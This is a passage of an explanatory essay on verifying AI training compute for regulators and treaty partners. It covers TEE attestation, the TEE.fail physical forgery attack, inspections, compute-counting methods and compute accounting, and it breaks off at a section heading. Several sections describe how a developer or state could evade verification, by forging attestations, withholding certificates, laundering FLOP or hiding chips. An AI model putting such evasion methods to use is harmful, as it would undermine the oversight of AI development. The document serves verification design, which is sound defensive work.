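Secrecy and verification still rely on the same technology. A modified program could send a customer's data to the Operator, so "you can't have privacy without integrity", as Gloria Z puts it. Both uses depend on a correct measurement, a sound signature and someone who has examined the code.

They also share many of their failures. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the TEE-based AI service that WhatsApp designed to keep users' messages private. Gloria Z reports that the audit heavily emphasized settings that could change the program's behaviour but weren't measured. An attacker could use such a gap to read private messages, and a Prover could use the same kind of gap to turn off logging without changing the measurement. Fixing the gap would help both the user and the Verifier.

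Gloria Z hopes that verification can build on this commercial work. When someone opens a private AI service on a phone, the app checks the server's attestation before sending anything. An auditor could request attestation from the same server without seeing any user's data. Companies are already paying to make such checks reliable, so governments wouldn't have to develop them from scratch.

But, as Gloria Z also observes, a company gains little extra from making its product robust against extreme adversaries. I expect companies to fix software flaws that a remote hacker could exploit, and to spend much less on resisting an owner who has months alone with the machine.

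### TEE.fail and the chip makers' response

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025. They showed that an attacker with physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 could make false attestations pass as genuine, including attestations for NVIDIA's GPUs.

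The chip makers didn't dispute the finding. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* does list fixes, released in December 2025, for a different flaw that also required physical access. The company describes them as an extra layer of defence. But according to the Ritual engineer's essay, no update can fix the weakness TEE.fail exploits, so it will last as long as the affected processors stay in use.

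NVIDIA's position is less clear. The August 2025 version of its white paper, which predates the disclosure of TEE.fail, promises protection against "basic physical attacks" but not against sophisticated ones. Hopper and Blackwell servers also depend on an Intel or AMD processor for part of their protection, and the makers of those processors exclude this kind of attack altogether. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a response to TEE.fail. The newer Vera Rubin racks use NVIDIA's Vera processor instead, so TEE.fail doesn't directly show whether they are vulnerable.

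Excluding physical attacks is easier to defend for clouds than it may sound. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, modern TEEs are meant to protect data even when an attacker fully controls the system's software. The data centre's operator has to protect the hardware, and large cloud companies take that job seriously. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at a Google data centre. An attacker there would need accomplices, any of whom might reveal the attack.

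A Prover that keeps the servers in its own building doesn't have to break in to reach them. The equipment needed for the attack is cheap, the staff have permission to open the servers, and nobody outside is watching. The excluded physical attack is therefore one of the first a Verifier should worry about.

### Rented clouds, private data centres and states

This matters less if the developer rents its cluster from a cloud company that vouches for where the machines are and who has been near them, which the chips can't do. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats this as a separate layer of evidence, on top of memory encryption and attestation. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds sign a statement that the machine is in their custody. Google's cloud doesn't do this for ordinary confidential virtual machines, so the engineer could run Google's published firmware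 in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from a Google data centre.

Intel has specified a standard method, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, for the owner of a building to sign for particular processors. When the engineer wrote the essay, Intel hadn't yet shipped the tools, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. Resetting a processor gives it a new identity and cancels the old endorsement, so a Verifier's inspectors could post guards, watch the reset and only then accept the new identity. A report forged under the old identity would no longer pass.

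A rented cluster is therefore the best of the three cases for a regulator. The developer would need the cloud company's help to tamper with the hardware, and the cloud company would be risking its business for another company's training run. This protection is weaker when the developer is a very large customer or when the cloud company has invested in it, and it is absent when a company such as Google trains models in its own data centres.

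When the developer owns the data centre, its signature on a custody statement adds nothing to its other claims. A domestic regulator still has legal powers to send inspectors, demand records and protect employees who report wrongdoing, all without the developer's consent. Attestation would then be one form of evidence among several, and the regulator could use inspections to look for the physical attacks that attestation doesn't cover.

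A treaty partner may have none of these powers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes as the worst case that the Prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The cloud company, the guards and the police are then on the developer's side. If the chip's maker is in the same country, the state might get false reports from the maker without touching the hardware.

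A state can also obtain cooperation without an open conspiracy. The Ritual engineer cites US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone about the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters show how a cloud company can come under a legal duty that its customers never hear of, although they don't require anyone to falsify evidence. A treaty partner would be wise to treat a rented cloud on the Prover's territory much like a data centre the Prover owns.

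### Guards, seals and inspections

The Verifier can try to address this weakness by controlling physical access to the hardware. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, and every device they handle. Inspectors would make other checks at random intervals, including of tamper-evident seals and the Verifier's sensors. The sensors would send the Verifier only an alarm, because the Prover has its own reasons to fear a foreign inspector standing next to its most valuable model. For the same reason, the Prover could require inspection teams to include people of different backgrounds who watch each other.

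Seals and cameras are only a helpful extra layer in this plan. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and so wants the equipment under constant physical watch. Baker and colleagues likewise list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still need to be designed and manufactured.

Checking every processor in person looks manageable for the inspectorate of a serious treaty, though a volunteer project would struggle. An existing project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider has a particular processor. The Ritual engineer says this doesn't scale, because somebody has to check every processor. The example cluster's 139 Vera Rubin racks would hold 5,004 CPUs. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 834 hours, or roughly two weeks for a team of ten.

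Repairs are a harder problem because parts fail constantly in a cluster this size. Technicians have a legitimate reason to open servers every day, and each visit is a chance to tamper. Guards would have to watch the repairs and check every replacement part. Unless inspectors can reset the machines' identities as described above, the guards would also have to arrive early, because a Prover that had the machines to itself for a month beforehand could have taken what it needed and left no trace.

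Attestation is still useful when the hardware is guarded, because each covers much of what the other misses. A guard can see that nobody has opened a rack but can't see which program is running in it. Attestation can identify the program if nobody has opened the rack. Even so, under Cankaya's plan the relying side never trusts a chip it didn't make itself, however well guarded, and the Verifier relies on external monitoring devices instead.

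### When the Prover has to stay hidden

A Verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya borrows an idea from cryptography, the covert adversary, who will cheat if it can do so unnoticed but badly wants to avoid being caught. Such a Prover stays honest if

$$p \times C > G$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $C$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the expected gain from cheating. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until something works. A covert one has to escape every check on every attempt, so several imperfect checks can add up to a strong deterrent.

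The chance that random inspection catches tampering depends on how many servers the Prover has tampered with. If it has tampered with 125 of the 1,250 servers, inspectors who open 30 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, assuming they would recognise the tampering once they opened the server. If the Prover has tampered with only five, the chance falls to about 11%. Repeating the inspection weekly with a new random sample raises it to about 77% after twelve visits.

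Whether a 77% chance of detection deters the Prover depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If the penalty for being caught is three times the gain from cheating, any chance of detection above one in three will deter it. If the gain is a lasting military advantage, it may outweigh any penalty the other side could impose, and even near-certain detection might not deter the Prover. The argument is therefore more convincing for a company facing a regulator than for a state that thinks it is in a decisive race.

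Cankaya concedes that the Prover could also build a replica of the verification system, test attacks on it in secret, and use only those that work reliably. The Prover would still have to defeat all the layers of the real system at once. But attestation alone is a single layer, and if a false report passes every check, attestation has no chance of detecting it. The deterrent has to come from the guards, the inspections and the risk that an employee talks. Baker and colleagues note that the risk of an employee talking depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

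Detection is also a weaker deterrent if nobody can tell cheating from an accident. A hash might fail to match because of a deliberate swap, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. In the example above, if the Prover could pass off six in ten discoveries as malfunctions, the effective probability of detection would drop from 77% to 31%, and cheating would again be worthwhile. A Verifier who treated every mismatch as a violation would also wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

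The Verifier may then have to convince others, such as allies who would share in any sanctions. In the basic covert-adversary model from cryptography, the party that detects cheating can't prove it to a third party. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that detection also produces a certificate that anyone can check. Signed attestations are a weaker substitute for such a certificate when physical access is enough to forge them. Two contradictory attestations from one chip would normally be strong evidence against its owner, but once outsiders know about the forgery risk, the Prover can blame someone else who had access, including the Verifier's own inspectors.

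## Can a certificate show how much compute a run used?

Suppose the guards have done their job and all 90 of the example cluster's daily certificates are genuine. Together, the certificates record 21.6 million GPU-hours on 10,000 identified chips. But regulators set their limits in operations, so the Verifier still has to work out how many operations the chips performed in those hours and which of those operations went into the model.

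### The thresholds

Dividing a threshold by a chip's peak speed gives the smallest number of GPU-hours that could reach it. For chips like the example's:

| Threshold | Where it applies | GPU-hours needed at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | EU: presumed to be a general-purpose model | 28,000 |
| $10^{24}$ | "Strict threshold" in the treaty draft of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 280,000 |
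| $10^{25}$ | EU: presumed to pose systemic risk | 2.8 million |
| $10^{26}$ | California's SB 53 | 28 million |

According to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching $10^{25}$ operations. Reporting a wrong figure has been riskier since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, from that date, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, counts both integer and floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

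The EU figure may change. Ansari reports that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising the figure to $10^{26}$. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass $10^{25}$ within months.

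### Counting from the model

In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. Running the model forward takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. With $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take the example cluster about $6 \times 5\times10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 3\times10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow this approximation for some dense language models.

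Software inside a TEE can count the weights it loads and the tokens it reads, and the chip can sign both numbers. Like the other fields that software fills in, these numbers are only as reliable as the program, so the Verifier has to examine the code to know that it counts every token.

The Verifier also has to check that the formula fits the model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, the run would take about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP and fall below the EU threshold.

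Long texts cause an error in the other direction. The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Relative to everything else, the missing part is roughly

$$\frac{n}{12\,w}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens and $w$ is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. For a width of 16,384 and texts of 8,192 tokens, this is only 4%. For texts of a million tokens, attention would take about five times as many operations as the rest of the model. (Developers usually do most of their training on much shorter texts.) The European Commission seems to have made a slip here. Its test for when the formula is safe compares $n/12$ with the number of parameters, whereas the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which it cites, compares it with the width. Practically every language model would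 pass the Commission's version.

### Counting from chip time

The Commission's other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the time in seconds, $H$ is the peak speed of one chip, and $U$ is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The example run's $3.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation is close to the figure from the model.

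Attestation helps a lot with the first three numbers. The signatures identify the chips, and the type of chip determines its peak speed. The Verifier can measure the time between its first and last challenges on its own clock, so it doesn't have to trust a clock in the Prover's building.

Utilisation is much harder to establish. Common monitoring tools display the share of time in which a GPU was doing anything at all, which can be close to 100% in a run that achieves 40% of peak throughput. The European Commission had to guess utilisation when it estimated a model's training compute from the model's published total of 370,000 H100-hours. It assumed 50% and got $6.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Assuming 30% would have given $4\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

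A Verifier can avoid guessing $U$ by setting it to 100%. This gives a ceiling of $7.8\times10^{25}$, which is low enough to show that these chips did not reach California's threshold during those 90 days. If specialists could show that nobody can train such a model on such a cluster at more than, say, 60% of peak, the ceiling would drop to $4.7\times10^{25}$. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open problem.

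Even the ceiling depends on the number format. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and the H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. A Verifier who knows only which chips the Prover used must therefore assume the fastest format they support. With 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling rises to $1.6\times10^{26}$, which is too high to rule out that the run crossed California's threshold. To lower it again, the Prover would need to show that the program used 16-bit numbers, which would mean letting the Verifier examine the code after all.

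### Counting on the chip

The chip could also count the operations itself. According to Ansari, the H100's performance counters already cover floating-point operations, but they weren't designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Users can control and reset them, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. If a TEE signed a counter's reading, the signature would not show whether the Prover had reset the counter beforehand.

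O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that users can't reset, connected to counters that can only go up and keep their value when the power is off. Saving the count after every operation would be too slow and wear out the memory, so they suggest saving it at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor holding enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. The TEE would then read the meter and sign the result. The Verifier would have to trust the meter's circuitry and its connection to the TEE, but not the Prover's program.

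Nobody sells an AI chip with a built-in compute meter, and Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research. A meter would also count everything the chip does, so if the same chip trains models and answers users' questions, software would have to split the total between the two jobs.

Counters can leak secrets because the number of operations may depend on the data. Suppose an encryption program works through a secret key one bit at a time, with one multiplication for a 0 and two for a 1. Anyone who reads the counter after every step can work out the key. CounterSEVeillance, the attack on AMD processors, exploits this kind of dependence. A single reading at the end reveals only the number of 1s, which for a random 256-bit key is about five bits of information. A meter that released one total per day would therefore be much safer than one that anybody could read at any moment.

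Even one total can be commercially sensitive. A competitor who learned that the run took $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP and used 10 trillion tokens could calculate that the model has 500 billion parameters. The Prover could avoid revealing the total by having the TEE compare it with the threshold and sign only the result.

### Counting from a graph of operations

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to count the operations behind a particular model rather than all the operations a chip performed. The developer declares each operation along with the data it used and produced. Together, the declarations form a compute graph, which links every result to the steps that led to it. The number of operations can be calculated from the declarations. For example, multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix takes about $2mkn$ operations.

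Some developers could declare the whole computation graph in advance. Those training a mixture-of-experts model would have to declare operations as they happen, because the data determines which weights the model uses. Software in a CPU's TEE could log the instructions it sends to the GPU and sign the log. The Verifier would then have to trust the GPU to execute the logged instructions, or recompute a random sample of the results to check them.

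The extra work is useful because a developer can report the total compute accurately but misdescribe how it was used. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre is serving users, when the whole facility is training one model. Another developer might present one long training run as several unrelated shorter ones.

Storing the whole graph would take a lot of space. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, which would add up to about 780 terabytes for the example run. Even that is probably too low, since it assumes ten instructions per second, and training programs often send a GPU hundreds or thousands. They therefore propose a running tally for counting FLOP:

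1. Each chip powers off and on again to clear its memory, then receives a new identity and a count of zero.
2. The chip's count goes up as it works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, it also sends its log, which has one count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data.
4. The receiving chip merges the two logs. Where both contain a count for the same chip, it keeps the larger one.
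5. When a result leaves the cluster, a signed copy of the log goes with it. The sum of the counts is the compute that could have contributed to the result.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate counts, A's log contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and the sum is the correct 3,000. Each count takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 10,000 chips would be only about 280 kilobytes.

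In Petrie and Aarne's full design, a dedicated device between the chip and the network keeps the log. TEE-backed software would be faster to deploy. Petrie and Aarne think it may be secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access.

Either version has to deal with what Petrie and Aarne call FLOP laundering. A Prover could train a model halfway, save it, and bring it back into the cluster disguised as ordinary data with a FLOP count of zero. Petrie and Aarne would hash all incoming data and admit it only if an auditor had inspected it or if it had been held long enough to make laundering impractical. If each workload could use at most $10^{26}$ FLOP and each restart required a three-month wait, reaching $10^{27}$ this way would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, as long as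 the system kept a record of the total.

### What counts towards a run

Even with a perfect count of operations, people can disagree about which ones to include. The European Commission has the most detailed rules, which generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. SB 53 has no comparable list.

**Repeated work.** To save memory, training programs often throw away intermediate results and compute them again when they need them. The Commission doesn't count the recomputation. If the example run recomputed all of its intermediate results, the chips would do about $4\times10^{25}$ operations, and a hardware meter would show that number instead of the official $3\times10^{25}$. The list doesn't cover steps that the cluster loses in a crash and repeats from the last checkpoint. These probably don't matter much, since with hourly checkpoints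 a hundred crashes would waste about 50 hours out of 2,160, or 2.3%.

The Commission's count of training compute excludes experiments that improve the final model only through what people learn from them. A developer who trains three versions and keeps one could leave out the other two on this basis. A certificate can identify all three runs, but it can't show whether anything besides human knowledge passed from one to another unless it also tracks the data.

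**Synthetic data and reinforcement learning.** If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for generating all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement learning in this rule, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since the model writes many attempted answers, called rollouts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the good ones.

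Rollouts can account for most of a run's compute. Generating a token takes about $2P$ operations, because the model only runs forward. Suppose the example model generates 10 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on a tenth of them. Generation takes $10^{25}$ FLOP and training takes $3\times10^{24}$. A Prover who applied the $6PD$ formula to the training tokens alone would report less than a quarter of the true total. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the separate reward models that grade the answers.

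**Distillation.** A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger "parent", and the Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the parent. A model could therefore stay legally below $10^{25}$ even if it learned most of its abilities from a parent trained with $10^{26}$. This looks like the largest gap in the rules, and better measurement wouldn't close it. Petrie and Aarne's tally would be stricter, because the parent's outputs would enter the cluster as outside data that needs an explanation.

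**Earlier models.** When a run starts from existing weights, the Commission adds the compute used to produce them. If the earlier model took $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP and the new run adds $3\times10^{24}$, the total passes $10^{25}$ even though neither run does alone. The chain of certificates therefore has to include the earlier run, and a model downloaded from the internet may not have certificates.

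A company that modifies somebody else's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission allows an error of 30% in estimates of training compute. If the estimates for the modification and the original model can both be off by that much, the true ratio could be anywhere from 18% to 62% when the reported ratio is one third.

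### Why a ceiling is easier to defend

Most of these disputes disappear if the Prover only has to show that a run stayed below a limit. A ceiling of chips × time × peak speed already includes idle time, crashes, recomputation and failed experiments, so excluding any of them can only lower the number. The Prover doesn't have to reveal the model's size or the number of tokens, and the Verifier doesn't have to understand the program, as long as both assume the fastest number format. The ceiling leaves out work done elsewhere, such as training an earlier model or generating data on other machines, and the Verifier has to add that separately.

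To confirm an exact count, the Verifier has to know that the Prover left nothing out and didn't pad the total with pointless multiplications. A Prover might pad the total to make a declared job look big enough to account for chips that were secretly doing something else.

The drawback is that a ceiling is only useful for runs well below the limit. A developer who wanted to use a ceiling to prove that a 90-day run stayed under the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold could use at most 1,286 of the example's chips, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who used all 10,000 chips at low utilisation would need one of the more precise methods, and even 30% accuracy might not be enough, because a reported $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP could mean an actual total of $1.04\times10^{25}$.

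A treaty limit of $10^{24}$ is even harder to check. At peak speed, the whole example cluster would reach it in 28 hours, so a ceiling provides almost no evidence about a cluster this size that claims to be serving users. More accurate counting has limited value because, by Gloria Z's calculation, 1% of a cluster like this could reach the limit in about 100 days.

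## Can a developer prove that no other chips contributed?

Even a perfect count of operations covers only reported work. If all 90 certificates from the example cluster are genuine, they prove that 10,000 chips ran a certain program on certain data. They are no evidence that those chips ran nothing else, that no other chips took part, or that the Prover handed over every certificate.

Signed reports can prove that the reported jobs ran, but not that no other jobs ran, because an unreported job leaves no document to contradict them. Shop receipts have the same limitation, since even a thousand of them can't prove that there were no other sales. A tax inspector who suspects missing receipts compares them with the stock that left the shelves. The closest equivalent for a data centre is to compare the reported jobs with the chip time used.

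Gloria Z describes completeness as an upper bound on the computing resources that the declarations leave out. This is more practical than demanding proof that nothing is missing, because the Verifier can tolerate a remainder too small to break the rule. Compute can be missing from the certificates in four ways:

| What the certificates fail to cover | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Chips inside the cluster that never attested | Chips exchange data only with attested peers, and each certificate lists every member |
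| Other jobs on machines that did attest | Attestation covers the whole machine, and the approved firmware stays in place |
| Certificates that the Prover withheld | Chips count their certificates and report the count with a fresh random number |
| Chips somewhere else | Registers, tracing of chips from the factory onwards, and intelligence |

Strong detection in one row doesn't make up for weak detection in another. Baker and colleagues point out that a Prover who wants to hide something will choose the place where detection is least likely. If the Verifier had a 95% chance of detecting a violation in three of these rows and a 30% chance in the fourth, its chance of catching such a Prover would be about 30%. A Prover could also stay under the limit in every row and still exceed the limit for the total, so each row's limit has to be lower than the total limit.

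### Unattested chips in the cluster

The plan by Baker and colleagues uses membership checks, encrypted links and member lists to guard against contributions from other chips. A machine that never attested has no key to the links, so it can't read the traffic or add to it.

The Verifier can compare the certificate's list of members with an inventory of the building. If inspectors count 140 racks of 72 chips and the certificate lists only the chips in 139, one rack is unaccounted for. The comparison is also useful to an honest operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a data centre could show that all the chips it bought are networked together, which would prove that none of them had gone to another site.

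The list covers the chips the cluster admitted, but not every machine that handled its files. A training cluster reads data from storage and writes checkpoints back to it, and a machine connected only to that storage would not appear on the list. The Verifier therefore also needs a record of what crosses the cluster's boundary. A machine with a stolen attestation key would look like a legitimate member, so someone still has to count the racks in person.

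### Other jobs on attested machines

The attestation report could rule out a second, unmonitored virtual machine on the same server only if it also covered the hypervisor, and if the approved hypervisor recorded every virtual machine it starts. Covering the hypervisor would reverse a basic choice in confidential computing, which leaves it out of the measurement so that customers don't have to trust it.

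NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode requires every GPU in the server to belong to the same virtual machine, so a second virtual machine would have no GPU to train on while the first is running. But the Prover could assign the GPUs to a different virtual machine the next day, so the approved firmware has to stay in place for the whole run.

Surprise tests could add some evidence between reports. Gloria Z describes a challenge in which the Verifier demands a quick calculation using the declared model's weights. A GPU that didn't already hold the weights in its own memory would answer too late. Baker and colleagues consider a related test in which a cluster must fill most of its memory with known data and then return it, leaving little room for anything else. Either test is evidence only about the moment it takes place, so the Verifier would have to repeat it at unpredictable times, and frequent tests would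 interrupt the training.

### Withheld certificates

The chain of hashes in the sample certificates would expose a gap in the middle of the series. But it can't reveal a certificate that came after the last one the Prover disclosed, or a separate series from a run that the Prover never mentioned.

Baker and colleagues propose that each chip count its certificates in secure storage, which could use tiny fuses that the chip burns or another kind of memory whose value can only go up. Only the approved system software could change the count. The count would include certificates still in progress, so a job that never finished would still be counted. At the end of the run, the Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns its count with a signature over both. The random number prevents the Prover from replaying an older, lower count. If a chip's count has gone up by 91 and the Verifier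 holds 90 certificates that list the chip, the Verifier is missing one certificate.

The chips could also store the certificates themselves and send the whole set on request. Ordinary memory would work, but it loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip would have to prove that it had stayed on, perhaps by returning a password that the Verifier sent at startup. This seems awkward for a large cluster, where chips often fail and restart. Baker and colleagues also mention chips that limit their own functions unless the Verifier confirms that it has received their certificates.

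A counter records certificates rather than jobs, so if the software could run a job without opening a certificate for it, the count would stay the same and still look correct. The counter is therefore only as reliable as the permanent firmware that controls it, and nobody has built that firmware.

### Chips somewhere else

Measurements inside one data centre cannot rule out that chips in another contributed. To rule that out, the Verifier needs an independent record of how many chips exist and where they are, such as a register of each chip's identity, owner and location. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the register by tracing random samples of chips from manufacture to disposal, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Owners of small numbers of chips could be exempt.

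Sampling works well for detecting large diversions of chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Suppose a register lists 2 million chips and 10,000 of them have gone to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 600 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that its owner can't produce. If only 1,000 chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 6,000 for the same chance.

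Only 129 of the example's chips, running at peak speed for 90 days, would reach the treaty draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Inspectors would need to sample about 46,000 chips to find one of them. Long before that, they would come across many chips missing for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown, an unrecorded sale or a typing error. The register also has to include chips sold before it existed, and Baker and colleagues think many of those could be traced afterwards.

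This problem is easier for a regulator when developers rent their chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute, check it against the accelerator-hours they billed, and report twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to accredited auditors. A customer could still split a run across several providers. If it divided $10^{25}$ FLOP evenly among five, each provider would record only $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so the providers would need to share their figures.

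Satellite images and on-site searches can help find secret data centres, but Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because a state could build underground or underwater, or train a model across many small sites. They put more weight on the chance that someone involved would talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project would also need builders, electricians and suppliers. But a state could keep the group small and watch it closely, and AI that takes over engineering work will reduce the number of people who have to know.

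Intelligence agencies can search for a hidden cluster without the Prover's cooperation, which makes them the natural last resort. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But other countries can't easily check a finding that comes from secret sources, and nobody can say in advance how likely an agency is to find a hidden cluster.

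### Balancing the books

For the chips that the Verifier does know about, there is a way to check all the other safeguards at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as showing that chips did not do a large training run by showing that they were doing something else. This is compute accounting, and it works like a balance sheet:

$$\text{capacity of known chips} = \text{declared work} + \text{idle time} + \text{unexplained remainder}$$

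If the chip time left unaccounted for is too small for a violation, the Prover has shown that no violation happened on those chips, which no single certificate could show. Withholding a certificate or running a second virtual machine would leave chip time unaccounted for, however the Prover tried to hide it.

How small the remainder has to be depends on the limit. Over 100 days, 1% of the example cluster's peak capacity is

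$$0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 8.64\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 8.6\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Over 100 days, 1% of the cluster's compute equals everything it could do in a single day, which is just short of the $10^{24}$ limit. Gloria Z's estimate that 1% would reach the limit in about 100 days assumes peak speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, it would take about 290 days. Either way, a balance accurate to 1% is barely good enough for a limit of $10^{24}$, although it would be ample for one of $10^{26}$.

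An accuracy of 1% is very ambitious. Capacity is simple to work out, but the Verifier can't just subtract the declared operations from it, because at 40% utilisation even an honest Prover leaves 60% of peak capacity unused. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier instead convert the declared work into chip-hours, by dividing the declared operations by the most that a chip could plausibly do in an hour on that job.

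Suppose the Verifier has confirmed that the 90-day run took $3.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, experts believe that nobody could run this job at more than 50% of peak, and meters show that the chips were switched off or idle for 5% of the time. The balance would look like this:

| Entry | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 10,000 chips over 90 days | 21.6 million | 100% |
| Declared training, at 50% of peak | 17.3 million | 80% |
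| Idle time | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Unexplained remainder | 3.2 million | 15% |

At 50% of peak, the remainder is enough for $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The Prover may be honest and have written slower software than the experts thought possible. If the experts lowered their estimate from 50% to 45%, the remainder would shrink to about 6%. Reducing it to 1% would require them to be sure that nobody could exceed 42.6%. Baker and colleagues expect significant error in such estimates even with good modelling, and suggest that the Verifier could give honest developers technical help to reach the efficiency it assumes.

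The Verifier could also balance operations instead of hours, if it could measure how many the chips performed, but recomputation would complicate the accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in which the chips performed $1.5\times10^{25}$. The extra $5\times10^{24}$ could be harmless repetition or an undeclared model trained with five times the treaty draft's limit. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the amount of recomputation. A complete ban would simplify the accounting but make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so this method works better for inference clusters than for training clusters.

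### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable is attractive because its readings don't pass through any chip or software that the Prover controls. Every operation takes energy, so the total energy ought to limit the total number of operations:

$$E = r \times C + E_0$$

Here $E$ is the energy on the meter, $C$ the number of operations, $r$ the average energy per operation, and $E_0$ the energy the machine uses for everything else. The Verifier knows $E$ and wants $C$, but $r$ isn't constant. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured $r$ on NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU, and got values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the variation came from the number format. The same meter reading could therefore fit amounts of computation that differ by a factor of about 25.

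They then worked out how much hidden computation a meter would fail to exclude, as a share of what the chip could have done in the declared number format. The answer depends on what else the Verifier knows:

| What the Verifier knows, added step by step | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
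| That any hidden work resembles two AI workloads the team measured | 7.1% |
| That the chip was in use throughout, which narrows $E_0$ | 5.9% |

The share can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are worst cases that a real chip might never reach. But the team ran a test in which hidden work equal to 41% of capacity stayed within the energy budget, so the true figure for the first row is between 41% and 116%.

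The improvement to 34% depends on the Verifier knowing the chip's clock speed, because energy per operation changes with speed and voltage. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. If the Verifier doesn't know it, Kimpson and colleagues put the figure at about 100%, so running the work again would gain the Verifier almost nothing. They also have no formula for a whole data centre. If the best case of 5.9% carried over to the example cluster, $4.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP could still go undetected over 90 days. A power meter could therefore help to enforce the higher thresholds but not the treaty draft's.

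### Recognising the kind of work

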